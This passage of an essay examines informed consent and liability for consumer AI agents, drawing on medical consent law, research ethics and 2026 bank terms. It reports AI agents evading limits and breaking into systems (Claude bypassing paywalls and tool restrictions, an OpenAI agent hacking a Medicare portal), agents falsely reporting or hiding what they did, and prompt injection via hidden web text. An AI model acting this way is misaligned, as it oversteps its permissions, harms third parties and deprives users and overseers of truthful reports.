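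| Data leak | Anything from trivial to ruinous, and impossible to undo | They monitor for unauthorised transfers | Connect a separate inbox |
| Prompt injection | As bad as whatever the attacker makes the agent do | They know of the attack and build defences against it | Keep the agent away from unfamiliar sites while it has access to her accounts |
| Breaking a third party's rules | Mostly falls on others, but she could lose an account | They have recorded cases on real websites | Keep it off sites that forbid agents |
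| False report of what it did | Small in itself, but it hides the other failures | They have studied cases in tests | Check with the airline directly |

Irreversible deletion is the clearest case, because the harm can be severe and a backup is easy to make. Vendors also have figures on the risks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the safety document for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model behaved destructively in 18–25% of coding tests in which testers supplied the beginning of its response, compared with 40–48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Those tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. The notes also report unauthorised data transfers in less than 0.0002% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. Even a rate that low could be material if the leaked data were a client's medical file, just as the tiny chance of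 death was material in Canterbury.

The risk of an unwanted purchase is usually less serious, but it is material under the FTC's test because a user who knew of it would probably set a spending cap, which is easy to do. It might not be material under a test that considered only whether the user would refuse the agent altogether.

The risk that an agent will break a third party's rules is harder to classify as material or immaterial. Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025, alleging that an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser shopped in customers' Amazon accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. Those customers might lose no money, though Amazon could close their accounts. A reasonable person might also want to know whether software acting in her name will trespass, even if the harm falls on somebody else. Materiality also depends heavily on the user, since a civil servant or a journalist could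 lose her job over an intrusion that would only embarrass someone else.

False reports by agents probably belong at the top of a list of dangers, though vendors seldom put them there. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes test cases in which agents altered records or hid a change to a program's code. If the traveller's agent books July but reports that it booked June, she loses the chance to cancel for free. Most of the other precautions in the table also work less well if she has to rely on the agent to tell her what went wrong.

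### A vendor's past incidents

Courts have disagreed about whether a surgeon's own record is material. In Johnson v. Kokemoor (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a patient's lawyers present evidence that her surgeon had little experience with her type of aneurysm and that more experienced surgeons had better results. In Duttry v. Patterson (2001), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a surgeon's experience had no bearing on informed consent, because the doctrine concerned the risks of the operation. With AI agents, it is hard to separate the vendor's record from the risks of the product. The vendor made the agent, so its record is part of the evidence of how risky the agent is.

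Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of incident on real websites. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

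A vendor could argue that these incidents have little relevance to the traveller because none involved a customer's errand, but that argument is stronger for some incidents than for others. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking exercises that it had been told were simulations. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed the model to attack anything, so the traveller could reasonably ignore these cases. Getting around a paywall is more relevant to the traveller, because an agent looking for cheap fares could easily encounter one. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic also took its October findings seriously enough to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.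 Somebody deciding whether to let an agent use the web would presumably want to know that.

The breach of an Australian Medicare portal shows how late such information can arrive. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from documents tabled in parliament. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government body, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company reported it on 10 September by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next afternoon. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

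Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Australian officials were furious about the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

The Australian government had the strongest claim to be told promptly, but users also had one. The agent was doing research, an ordinary task, and when it was refused, it broke in somewhere else. Anyone who connected an OpenAI agent to their accounts between 12 August and the news coming out in September did so without information the company already had. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the portal's weakness before the government could fix it, but it could have described the behaviour without naming the site, as Anthropic did with most of its October cases.

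Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare vendors, because a company that searches harder finds more, and one that has never looked could truthfully report none. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one from January 2026. It later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Users need to know what the agent did in an incident, whether the product they are using could do the same, and what the vendor has changed.

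### What vendors publish and what the law requires

Anthropic publishes a long document on testing and safety, called a system card, with each new model. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included safety tests of agents that write code or operate a computer. Researchers can learn a great deal from these documents, but a traveller booking a hotel is unlikely to open one. Under Canterbury, a doctor must volunteer the material risks without waiting for the patient to ask. By that standard, publishing a risk on a website does not amount to telling the traveller about it.

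EU law protects users more than American law does, though much of it predates agents. The AI Act requires companies to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents, but only to regulators. The older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from omitting material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision. The Digital Content Directive of 2019 is stricter. If a digital service falls short of what consumers can reasonably expect, the seller is responsible unless it specifically told the customer about the shortfall and the customer expressly and separately accepted it, so one click on the whole agreement would not be enough. If consumers can reasonably expect an agent not to buy tours they never mentioned, the seller would need their separate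 acceptance of that risk to avoid responsibility, which looks a lot like the separate box that Nancy Kim proposed.

American rules on what companies must tell users are mostly general, such as the FTC's. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, and to notify a state emergency office of critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. The Act is aimed at catastrophes, so it would not require a developer to report that an agent had deleted a user's inbox.

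Product liability law may help more. Sellers generally have to warn of dangers they know or should know about, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* extends this duty to some dangers they discover after the sale, if they can identify the customers at risk and reach them with a useful warning. Although a tractor maker might struggle to do that, an agent vendor has every user's email address and can show a notice on their screen the same day. The main obstacle is that courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

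### Too many warnings

Critics of disclosure object that a user who receives forty warnings will notice none of them. In Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products (1988), a worker burned in a propane fire argued that the gas supplier should have given more detailed warnings. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". In Montgomery, the UK Supreme Court similarly held that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature.

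This is a strong objection to listing every known failure, but the tests of materiality are meant to keep such lists short. Organising the warnings by consequence instead of cause also helps. An agent can delete a folder for dozens of technical reasons, but the user only needs to know that it might, and that she should make a backup. For the Lisbon trip, four warnings would cover most of what matters: the agent may spend money she did not intend to, delete things she cannot recover, send private messages to strangers, or falsely report that it has done something. Each warning could appear when it becomes relevant, such as the one about spending when she connects her card. How to word the warnings so that people act on them is a separate problem.

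Vendors have a reason to list more than the material risks. If every disclosed danger might later support a defence that the customer assumed the risk, a cautious lawyer will disclose them all, and the customer will be less likely to notice the few that should have changed her mind. Courts could remove much of this incentive by refusing to let vendors rely on warnings buried deep in a long document.

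## The view that people can consent to risks no one can foresee

A vendor could warn the traveller about every risk it knows of and still leave out failures nobody has discovered. If consent requires knowing the risks, no one can consent to those failures. In 1989 the philosophers Susan Dodds and Karen Jones used a similar argument against surrogacy contracts. They wrote that a woman can't know before a pregnancy how attached she will become to the child, so she can't give fully informed consent to part with it.

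This argument would also rule out a lot of respectable research. Animal tests can't reveal everything a new drug will do to the first people who take it. Half a million people gave samples and health information to UK Biobank for studies that nobody had yet designed. Few ethicists think these volunteers' consent was worthless. People who hold the third view conclude that consent to unforeseeable risks is possible, and they try to work out what makes it valid.

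Whether people can consent to unforeseeable risks depends partly on the kind of ignorance involved. *Informed Consent, Error and Suspending Ignorance* distinguishes error (believing something false) from "suspending ignorance" (roughly, knowing that one doesn't know). If the traveller believes that her agent can only book flights, she is in error, and she is authorising something other than what she thinks. If she knows that it may fail in ways nobody can list, an unexpected failure does not show that she misunderstood what she agreed to. So telling users that some risks are unknown can be a useful disclosure.

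Telling people honestly that the risks are unknown can't be enough to make their consent meaningful. A stranger handing out unmarked pills could honestly say he has no idea what they do. Besides being told what isn't known, a volunteer in a drug trial can rely on other people to have checked the drug, to watch for problems and to stop the trial if any arise.

### Radical ignorance

*AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) builds a theory of consent to AI on this reliance. Some AI systems can change how they operate over time, so a person who accepts the terms today can't know what she is agreeing to in future. The article calls this radical ignorance and concludes that informed consent to such systems is impossible. But it notes that people also face radical ignorance in other settings where their consent still seems good. It argues that consent can be valid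 without being perfectly informed when institutions protect people's autonomy. It proposes identifying the conditions that achieve this and using them to design better consent elsewhere, including for AI.

*Data over dialogue* (2025) warns, for example, that medical AI that keeps learning after a hospital installs it may abruptly lose old abilities (catastrophic forgetting) or develop biases it didn't have at launch. Copies at two hospitals can also become so different that a standard leaflet no longer describes either. Patients may therefore need to know about the risks of the particular system treating them.

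The theory fits consumer agents less well, because much of the change comes from the vendor, which replaces the model or gives the agent a new tool. Someone who accepted the terms when dots launched may not have expected them to use stored passwords later, but OpenAI knew about that ability before releasing it and could easily tell users about it. It is much harder to tell users what an agent will do on a web page that nobody has tested it on. Institutions matter most for this unpredictable behavior, since a planned upgrade needs only a new request for permission.

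### How research ethics handles the unknown

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human participants, requires researchers to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of a study (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019). Where appropriate, they must also say that a treatment may carry risks that are "currently unforeseeable" and promise to pass on significant new findings that might make participants want to leave. Participants can quit at any time without penalty. If a study involves more than minimal risk, researchers must explain whether injured participants would get treatment or compensation, although the rule does not require them to offer either.

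The Common Rule also bans consent wording that waives or appears to waive participants' legal rights, or that releases researchers from liability for negligence. A researcher who copied the negligence disclaimer found in most AI tools' terms into a consent form would break the rule. A warning that an agent's "actions may contain errors" resembles the Common Rule's sentence about unforeseeable risks, but it lacks the protections that accompany that sentence.

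Biobanks rely on broad consent, which covers unspecified future uses within stated limits and under oversight. Under the Common Rule, researchers must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies that follow. They must also say what material they might share and how long they might keep it. If they don't plan to give donors details of each study, they must say so and warn that donors might have refused some of the studies. The reasonable-person test would work well for agents. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon would expect it to try a second airline if the first is sold out, but would not expect it to buy a $900 tour of the Algarve.

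The Common Rule allows broad consent only for storing and reusing identifiable data and biological samples. For studies that intentionally expose people to substances, an Environmental Protection Agency rule does not allow broad consent to replace ordinary informed consent to the exposure.

This restriction exposes a weakness in the comparison with agents. A biobank donor doesn't know which studies will use her blood, but a bad study can hardly injure her physically, although it could reveal private information. A drug volunteer knows which drug he will get and when, but not what it will do to him. Research rules leave either the uses or the effects open, but not both. Neither precedent covers an agent user, who doesn't know which actions the agent will take or what harm they might do.

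Two newer models would give people more say after they first agree. Jane Kaye and colleagues, in *Dynamic consent* (2015), describe a digital interface where participants can see how researchers use their data and can change their choices as new uses arise. Hugging Face's *Can AI Be Consentful?* suggests a similar approach for AI, in which permissions change as the system's capabilities do. For example, when OpenAI gave dots the ability to use stored passwords, a dynamic system would have asked each user about that ability separately and kept it off until she answered.

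Asking for consent again later also helps when people can understand a risk only by living with it. *Consent in flux* (2026) discusses volunteers with brain implants, some of whom come to experience the device as part of themselves. Even if their original consent was valid, it should not by itself settle whether researchers can later remove the implant. Using an agent for a month is a much milder experience, but it would still teach the traveller things that a sign-up screen could not.

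Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent, in which people decide in advance how they want researchers to ask for their consent. One person might want a separate request for every commercial study, give broad consent to university research and refuse genetic studies. Autonomy settings already let users do part of this with agents. The traveller can let her agent search freely, make it ask before buying and forbid it to delete anything. A full version would also let her choose how the vendor asks about changes to the agent itself. Someone who dislikes interruptions could accept minor updates in advance and ask to hear only about new powers over her money.

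### Consent as a waiver

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill describe consent as a waiver. People already have claims against one another, such as the claim that nobody may cut them open or take their property. A person who consents waives one of these claims, for a particular party and purpose, and keeps the rest. A patient who agrees to have her appendix out lets the surgeon cut her, but she doesn't excuse him for doing it carelessly.

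On this account, the person must know which claim she is waiving and have good grounds for trusting the other party, but she does not need a complete list of consequences. This makes consent to unknown risks easier to defend, though it protects vendors less than they might hope. The traveller has waived her claim that nobody else may use her card, but only for flights and a hotel. The waiver does not cover the Algarve tour or the vendor's own negligence.

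*Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* discusses Pickering's proposal for "trust-based consent", in which the trusted party must keep showing that it deserves trust after the user has agreed. Under this proposal, OpenAI's delay in reporting the Medicare breach would count against the company, even for users whose own agents had worked perfectly.

### Whether broad consent is informed

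Critics object that broad consent is not informed consent. Vilhjálmur Árnason, writing about Iceland's plan for a national health database, argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general. *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent* (2025) accepts that broad consent is efficient but warns that it can undermine participants' autonomy because they learn too little about future research. If a brief mention of "future uses" counts as informing people, any company can obtain informed consent to anything by describing it vaguely.

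Mark Sheehan replies in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011) that people can make an informed choice to let somebody else decide. Someone who asks a friend to pick her hotel has made a good decision if she knows the friend and has set a budget. This is a strong reply, but although she no longer needs details of every hotel, she still needs to know who will choose, within what limits, and what happens if the choice is bad. The traveller knows almost none of this about her agent's vendor. She probably couldn't say who checks its safety tests or what would make the vendor switch the agent off.

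Other defenders concede that consent to unforeseeable risks can't be fully informed, and rely on protections instead. Christine Grady and colleagues (2015) treat broad consent as combining initial consent, oversight of later projects and, where feasible, continuing communication with donors. *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* concludes that consent alone can't ensure ethical data governance, whichever consent model a researcher chooses. The Bioethics Today editorial *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues more generally that many medical decisions rest on balancing beneficence and justice rather than on the patient's consent. On this defence, consent is worth much less when the protections are missing.

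Research volunteers often misunderstand even what researchers tell them. Halpern, Paolo and Huang report in *Informed consent for early-phase clinical trials* that up to 94% of patients join phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, expecting a significant medical benefit, although few patients in these trials have ever received one. *Improved participants' understanding in a healthy volunteer study* cites healthy volunteers who could not name the drug they were taking. A sceptic could say that society simply tolerates uninformed consent in research. The best answer is that an ethics committee must find the risks reasonable before researchers ask anyone to volunteer, so a participant's misunderstanding is less dangerous than a customer's.

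### The TGN1412 trial

A 2006 London trial of the drug TGN1412 severely tested these protections. The German company TeGenero hoped the drug, an antibody, would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis by stimulating immune cells. The research company Parexel ran the trial in a unit at Northwick Park Hospital and offered healthy men £2,000 each. According to *Ethical Considerations in Phase I studies*, a teaching case, the men received 1/500 of the highest dose used in animals.

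On 13 March, six men received the drug and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* that within 90 minutes all six men given the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction, with headaches, back pain, nausea and falling blood pressure. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. Two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16. All six survived, but the law firm Leigh Day, which represented some of them, says that doctors warned some of the men on discharge of a possible higher risk of cancer and autoimmune disease.

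The disaster was only partly unforeseeable. The men had suffered a cytokine storm, a runaway release of the chemicals that immune cells use as signals. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) quotes a letter to the ethics committee, on TeGenero's notepaper, that described the risk of such a reaction as low but did not rule it out. TeGenero knew what kind of harm might occur but badly misjudged how likely and severe it would be. The mistake was not obvious, since government scientists who later tested the drug on blood could not reproduce the storm, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007).

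The consent form did not convey this uncertainty. Bloomberg showed it to several ethicists, whose criticisms appear in *What Did Parexel Tell the Participants in the TGN 1412 Trial?* (2006). The form reported no significant side effects in animals and compared a burst of cytokines to hives. Michael Goodyear, one of the ethicists, complained that it never plainly told the men the drug would stimulate their immune systems. The first page said they could leave at any time without giving a reason, but page nine added that Parexel need not pay them if they left. One volunteer, Raste Khan, assumed he had an even chance of getting the placebo, but the chance was one in four. He also recalled staff asking him to sign before hearing the explanation. Parexel replied that the regulator had confirmed the trial followed the approved plan, but the regulator had not reviewed the form.

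The TGN1412 volunteers are poor examples of valid consent to the unknown, because a man who thinks the worst outcome is something like hives is mistaken about the risk. Their case better shows how vendors might misuse the idea, by calling a harm unforeseeable when they foresaw it but thought it unlikely. If the risk was material, they should have disclosed it.

The regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial, but their reviews did not protect the men either. The committee asked sensible questions about the payment and wanted a simpler information sheet, but the Royal Statistical Society found that neither body had questioned the timing of the doses. Parexel infused the men ten minutes apart. Symptoms took about an hour to appear, so staff had dosed nearly everyone before the first man reacted. The regulator suspended the trial the next day. It also criticised Parexel for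 having no formal arrangement for 24-hour medical cover, although The Scientist's *Drug effect blamed in UK trial* reported that this probably did not cause the injuries.

Other protections worked better. The men were steps from a public hospital's intensive care unit, and Leigh Day won compensation for some of them. But TeGenero filed for insolvency that July, showing that a promise of compensation may be worth little without insurance. The Royal Statistical Society recommended insuring every healthy volunteer in a first human trial and spacing doses far enough apart to see whether anyone falls ill. From May 2006, the regulator required extra expert advice before approving trials of similar drugs. Sponsors of six other first-in-human studies agreed to suspend them until they had that advice.

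For agents, the equivalent of a gap between doses is a staged release. OpenAI released dots in two stages about three months apart, which was long enough for many problems to surface. But a staged release protects later users only if the vendor looks for harm to early users and is willing to stop the release.

### What agent users have instead

| Protection | Research participant | Ordinary agent user |
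|---|---|---|
| Independent review | An ethics committee must approve the study first, and a regulator usually reviews new drugs | Outsiders test some models, but the vendor generally decides whether to launch |
| Stopping rule | The study plan can set results that halt it, and a regulator can suspend a drug trial | She has an off-switch and perhaps a spending cap, and the vendor decides when to suspend a feature |
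| Withdrawal | She can leave at any time without penalty | She can disconnect her accounts, but completed actions stand |
| Monitoring | Staff watch for harm and must pass on significant new findings | The vendor monitors some activity and largely decides which incidents to tell users about |
| Care or compensation | The form must explain what is available, and she keeps her right to sue for negligence | She has her card's protections and a claim that the terms may cap at about $100 |

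Research participants and users of AI agents differ less in their ability to withdraw than it seems. The Prindle Institute's *When You Withdraw Permission From an AI Agent, Who Has to Listen?* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to arrange a repair for an elderly neighbour and then cancels. The screen shows that the task has stopped, but the contractor already has the work order, and a reminder still goes out the next morning. Similarly, a volunteer who withdraws can't remove an antibody from his blood. But research participants have staff to look after them once they stop, whereas the traveller would have to contact the hotel, the airline and anyone else herself. Stopping an agent can also fail altogether, as it did with the Gmail inbox.

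Vendors have one advantage over researchers, in that they can monitor on a larger scale. Anthropic's search for hacking incidents covered far more evidence than any first-in-human trial produces, and a vendor can repair or disable every copy of an agent within hours. Users benefit only as far as the vendor chooses to act on what it finds. Users are worst off when it comes to compensation, because the terms leave most losses with them and nobody has to insure them.

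A vendor could fairly reply that it shouldn't need a hospital's safeguards to book a hotel. The men at Northwick Park risked their lives to test a drug that could not benefit them, while the traveller risks some money for her own convenience. This is persuasive for small errands, and she can keep the possible loss small by limiting what the agent can spend. If she gives it a prepaid card with $1,200 on it, she can't lose more than that through the card payments, whatever goes wrong. She can decide that she can afford to lose the money without foreseeing how she might lose it. Similarly, a backup limits the harm if the agent deletes her files.

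She can't similarly limit what might leak from her inbox, so her consent is weakest there. Consenting to an agent's unknown risks seems reasonable when the agent has a card with a spending limit and copies of her files. The same consent would mean much less from a lawyer who connected an account full of clients' letters, unless the vendor offered protections closer to those given to research participants.

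A vendor might voluntarily promise such protections, including outside reviewers, prompt notice of incidents and a fund for injured users. But the terms of most AI tools let the provider change them unilaterally. If a user's consent is valid only because of the protections, it stops being valid when the vendor removes them. For the same reason, the user can't waive the protections as part of that consent. The Common Rule avoids this problem by forbidding researchers to ask participants for such a waiver.

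## The view that some protections should not be open to waiver

An American worker can't agree to work for less than the minimum wage, and in most states a tenant can't sign away the right to a habitable home. People who hold the fourth view want similar safety floors for AI agents, meaning protections that apply whatever the user has agreed to. Above the floor, users could take as many risks as they liked.

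### The case for a floor

In *Murky Consent* (2024), an article about privacy law, the legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that most consent to data collection is a fiction and that better notices won't make it real. He still wants courts to give it some effect, because people would otherwise lose services they want. Under his proposal, consent would give a company a limited licence, subject to duties that the user can't waive. The company would have to seek consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risks.

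Under this approach, the traveller's agent could use her card for the Lisbon trip, but her click would not make her pay for the Algarve tour. Consent can transfer a risk because it shows that someone decided to take it. If the vendor can predict that nearly everyone will click no matter which side the clause favours, her click is hardly evidence that she decided anything about the clause.

Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accident law, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that losses should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the accident at the lowest cost. Suppose a vendor has a million users, and each year a thousand of them lose $900 each to a purchase they never asked for, a total of $900,000. The vendor could prevent most of these losses with a $200,000 check that compares each purchase with the user's request. Users could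 also prevent them by each spending an hour a year watching the agent shop, but even if their time is worth only $10 an hour, that would cost $10 million.

If the terms leave these losses with users, the vendor has little direct reason to pay for the check, and no sensible user will give up an hour to avoid an average loss of 90 cents. Users could in theory each pay the vendor 20 cents to add the check, but they don't know how large the risk is or that such a check is possible. A rule that makes the vendor pay for the losses gives it a reason to add the check, and the terms should not be able to waive that rule.

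The same test would leave some losses with the user. She can back up her photographs more cheaply than a vendor can guarantee never to delete them, and only she knows how much she can afford to spend. Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in 1972 by asking who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The vendor is almost always best placed to do this for faults inside the model.

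The traveller can't consent on behalf of the other wedding guests, so the argument from harm to others doesn't depend on the quality of her own consent. States make drivers carry liability insurance for a similar reason, because a driver can't accept a risk on behalf of the person she hits. This is the strongest case for protections that users can't waive, but it doesn't cover mistakes that harm only the traveller, such as a wasted hotel deposit.

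### Floors that already exist

Hugo Tunkl signed a release when he entered a University of California hospital in 1956. It excused the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence as long as it had chosen them carefully. He later sued over his treatment there. There was evidence that he had been in great pain and under sedation when he signed, but the jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant. In Tunkl v. Regents (1963), the California Supreme Court nevertheless invalidated the release because it affected the public interest.

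The court listed six typical features of such a contract, though not all have to be present. The business is suitable for public regulation, provides a service of great importance to the public, and serves anyone who qualifies. It has much more bargaining power than its customers and uses a standard form with no option to pay extra for protection against negligence. The customer's person or property also comes under the control of the business.

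Consumer agents fit the last two features well. The traveller's money and files come under the agent's control, and she can't buy a version with fuller liability. But nobody needs an agent to book a hotel, and California courts have generally enforced releases for gyms and recreational sports because people can do without these activities. Agents would fit Tunkl better if people came to depend on them to file taxes or claim benefits. Even for optional activities, the California Supreme Court held in City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court (2007), which concerned a girl who drowned at a summer camp, that a release could not cover gross negligence.

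Where a user keeps her right to sue for negligence, the vendor can be liable even if it shows that nobody could have foreseen exactly what its agent did, provided the type of harm was foreseeable. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys explored it, a lamp fell in, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable type of harm and that the exact way they happened did not matter. In The Wagon Mound (1961), by contrast, a ship's charterers carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour but were not liable for the fire that followed, because the evidence was that nobody could have foreseen the oil burning on water.

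By this reasoning, a vendor could not escape liability just because it had not foreseen the purchase of a tour of the Algarve, since unwanted purchases are a known type of harm. The traveller would still have to show that the vendor had been careless, and she would probably still have to bear any harm of an entirely new type herself.

Europe's new Product Liability Directive bars companies from excluding or limiting their liability for defective products by contract. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

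However, the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data that the owner does not use professionally. An EU user who lost fifteen years of family photographs to a defective agent could therefore claim, although she might have no claim if she could restore them from a backup for free. She could not use the directive to recover the price of the tour, because that loss is purely financial, or to claim for a leak of private messages. In most member states, a manufacturer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. But a vendor that still controls its agent through updates can't rely on what was known at launch.

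The older Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 also covers financial losses. A term that the consumer did not negotiate does not bind her if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2012 that judges may not rewrite an unfair term into a fair one, because companies would then risk nothing by including unfair terms. A court could therefore strike out an entire clause that made users pay for everything an agent did, even for losses that a milder clause could have made them bear.

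The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test and some absolute rules. A trader can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence, or its duty to perform a service with reasonable care and skill. It also can't cap damages for a careless service below the price the consumer paid. A vendor that caps damages at a year's subscription might comply with that rule, but the cap would still have to be fair. The law is also unsettled on whether an agent is a service or "digital content", which has its own rules.

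### The banks' new terms

In autumn 2026, American banks started a dispute about a much older minimum protection. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that banks had detected personal agents inside customers' accounts. Colliander (2026) reports in *Bankerna* that JPMorgan Chase's terms of 27 October forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's details, and make a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway accept all risks and losses. Citi and PNC changed their terms in November.

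The new section of Citi's online agreement (2026) is especially broad. Citi cautions customers against using outside agents at all. If a customer gives an outside agent her login, Citi treats everything the agent does as "authorized by You", even if it contradicts her instructions. Citi also treats what somebody else does with her login as authorized if the login leaks from the agent. The section does not apply to AI tools that Citi provides.

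Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) told customers that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". It said they did not need to do anything, since using the service after 24 November would count as acceptance. Colliander reports that customers must also withdraw an agent's access in time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. A spokesperson said that customers can grant and withdraw access outside the bank's systems, so the bank can't always see when they do. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could prove she had told the agent to stop but it carried on.

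These terms extend an existing rule about people whom a customer appoints. Under the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), a transaction by such a person counted as authorised even if the customer "did not want or intend" it, and the customer was responsible for it unless the law prohibited that.

The main law here is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which covers debit cards and bank transfers but not credit cards. The Act prohibits agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers. One of these rights is a limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorised transfers, generally $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss. The limit does not depend on how careful she was. A customer who writes her PIN on her card keeps the same protection, according to the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the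 Act.

Whether the Act helps the traveller depends on what counts as unauthorised. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. It does not count if she gave that person the means of access, unless she has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. According to the commentary, this holds even when the person exceeds her instructions. If she lends her brother her card and PIN to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, she is liable for the full $500.

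Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so an agent is not obviously one. But this probably doesn't help the traveller. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If its vendor initiated the transfer, she gave an organisation access, just as she gave it to her brother. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has decided the question. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, argues that the liability limits may not apply when agents are involved (CBA). The law firm Dickinson Bradshaw warns banks in *New Reg E liability the AI bought that not me* (2026) that they may nevertheless have to pay for agents' mistakes.

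Suppose the traveller gives her agent the login to her bank account so that it can pay the hotel.

| What happens | The banks' terms | The Act and Regulation E |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the hotel twice | She is responsible | Probably the same, although the hotel may owe her a refund |
| The agent buys the Algarve tour | She is responsible | Probably the same, because she gave it access and it exceeded her instructions |
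| Hidden text on a web page makes the agent send $900 to a thief | Citi treats the transfer as authorised | Unsettled, since she gave the agent access but gave the thief none |
| A thief steals her login from the vendor and empties the account | Citi treats the transfers as authorised | Probably unauthorised, so her liability is limited |
| The agent keeps paying after she has told the bank to stop it | Wells Fargo may ask for proof that she withdrew access | Unauthorised once the bank has had her notice |

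Citi's terms are most open to challenge over the stolen login. The traveller never gave the thief access, and her carelessness in sharing the login does not increase her liability. If a court accepted this, Citi's clause would be an attempt to waive a right under the Act, and she could ignore it. Citi's sentence about agents' errors makes an exception for applicable law, but its sentence about leaked logins does not. Citi also disclaims any obligation to investigate whether an agent's actions were valid, but the Act requires a bank to investigate errors that customers report in time and to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

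The terms covering the agent's own mistakes mostly restate what the Act probably already allows. A ban on waivers protects only existing rights, and in 1978 Congress gave people little protection against those they had trusted with access to their accounts.

Congress could extend the Act to cover agents' mistakes, but the bank would then pay for faults it did not cause and can't repair, which would give it good reason to block agents altogether. Calabresi's test suggests that the vendor should bear most of the cost. The UK's rules on payment scams show how such a scheme might work. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, even though the customer approved it. The sending and receiving institutions split the cost equally. When an agent makes a mistake, the bank could refund the customer at once and then recover the money from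 the vendor.

US regulators have moved slowly. In October, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reported that officials privately welcomed the banks' restrictions but thought the law on authorisation and liability might need clarifying. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that federal banking agencies had left agents out of their guidance all year, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to cover them.

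Scrutiny of the terms themselves began to emerge on 7 December, when PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported it. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Fairness is a broader question than waiver, because a term can respect every right in the 1978 Act and still be unfair. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect the use of agents to lead to litigation.

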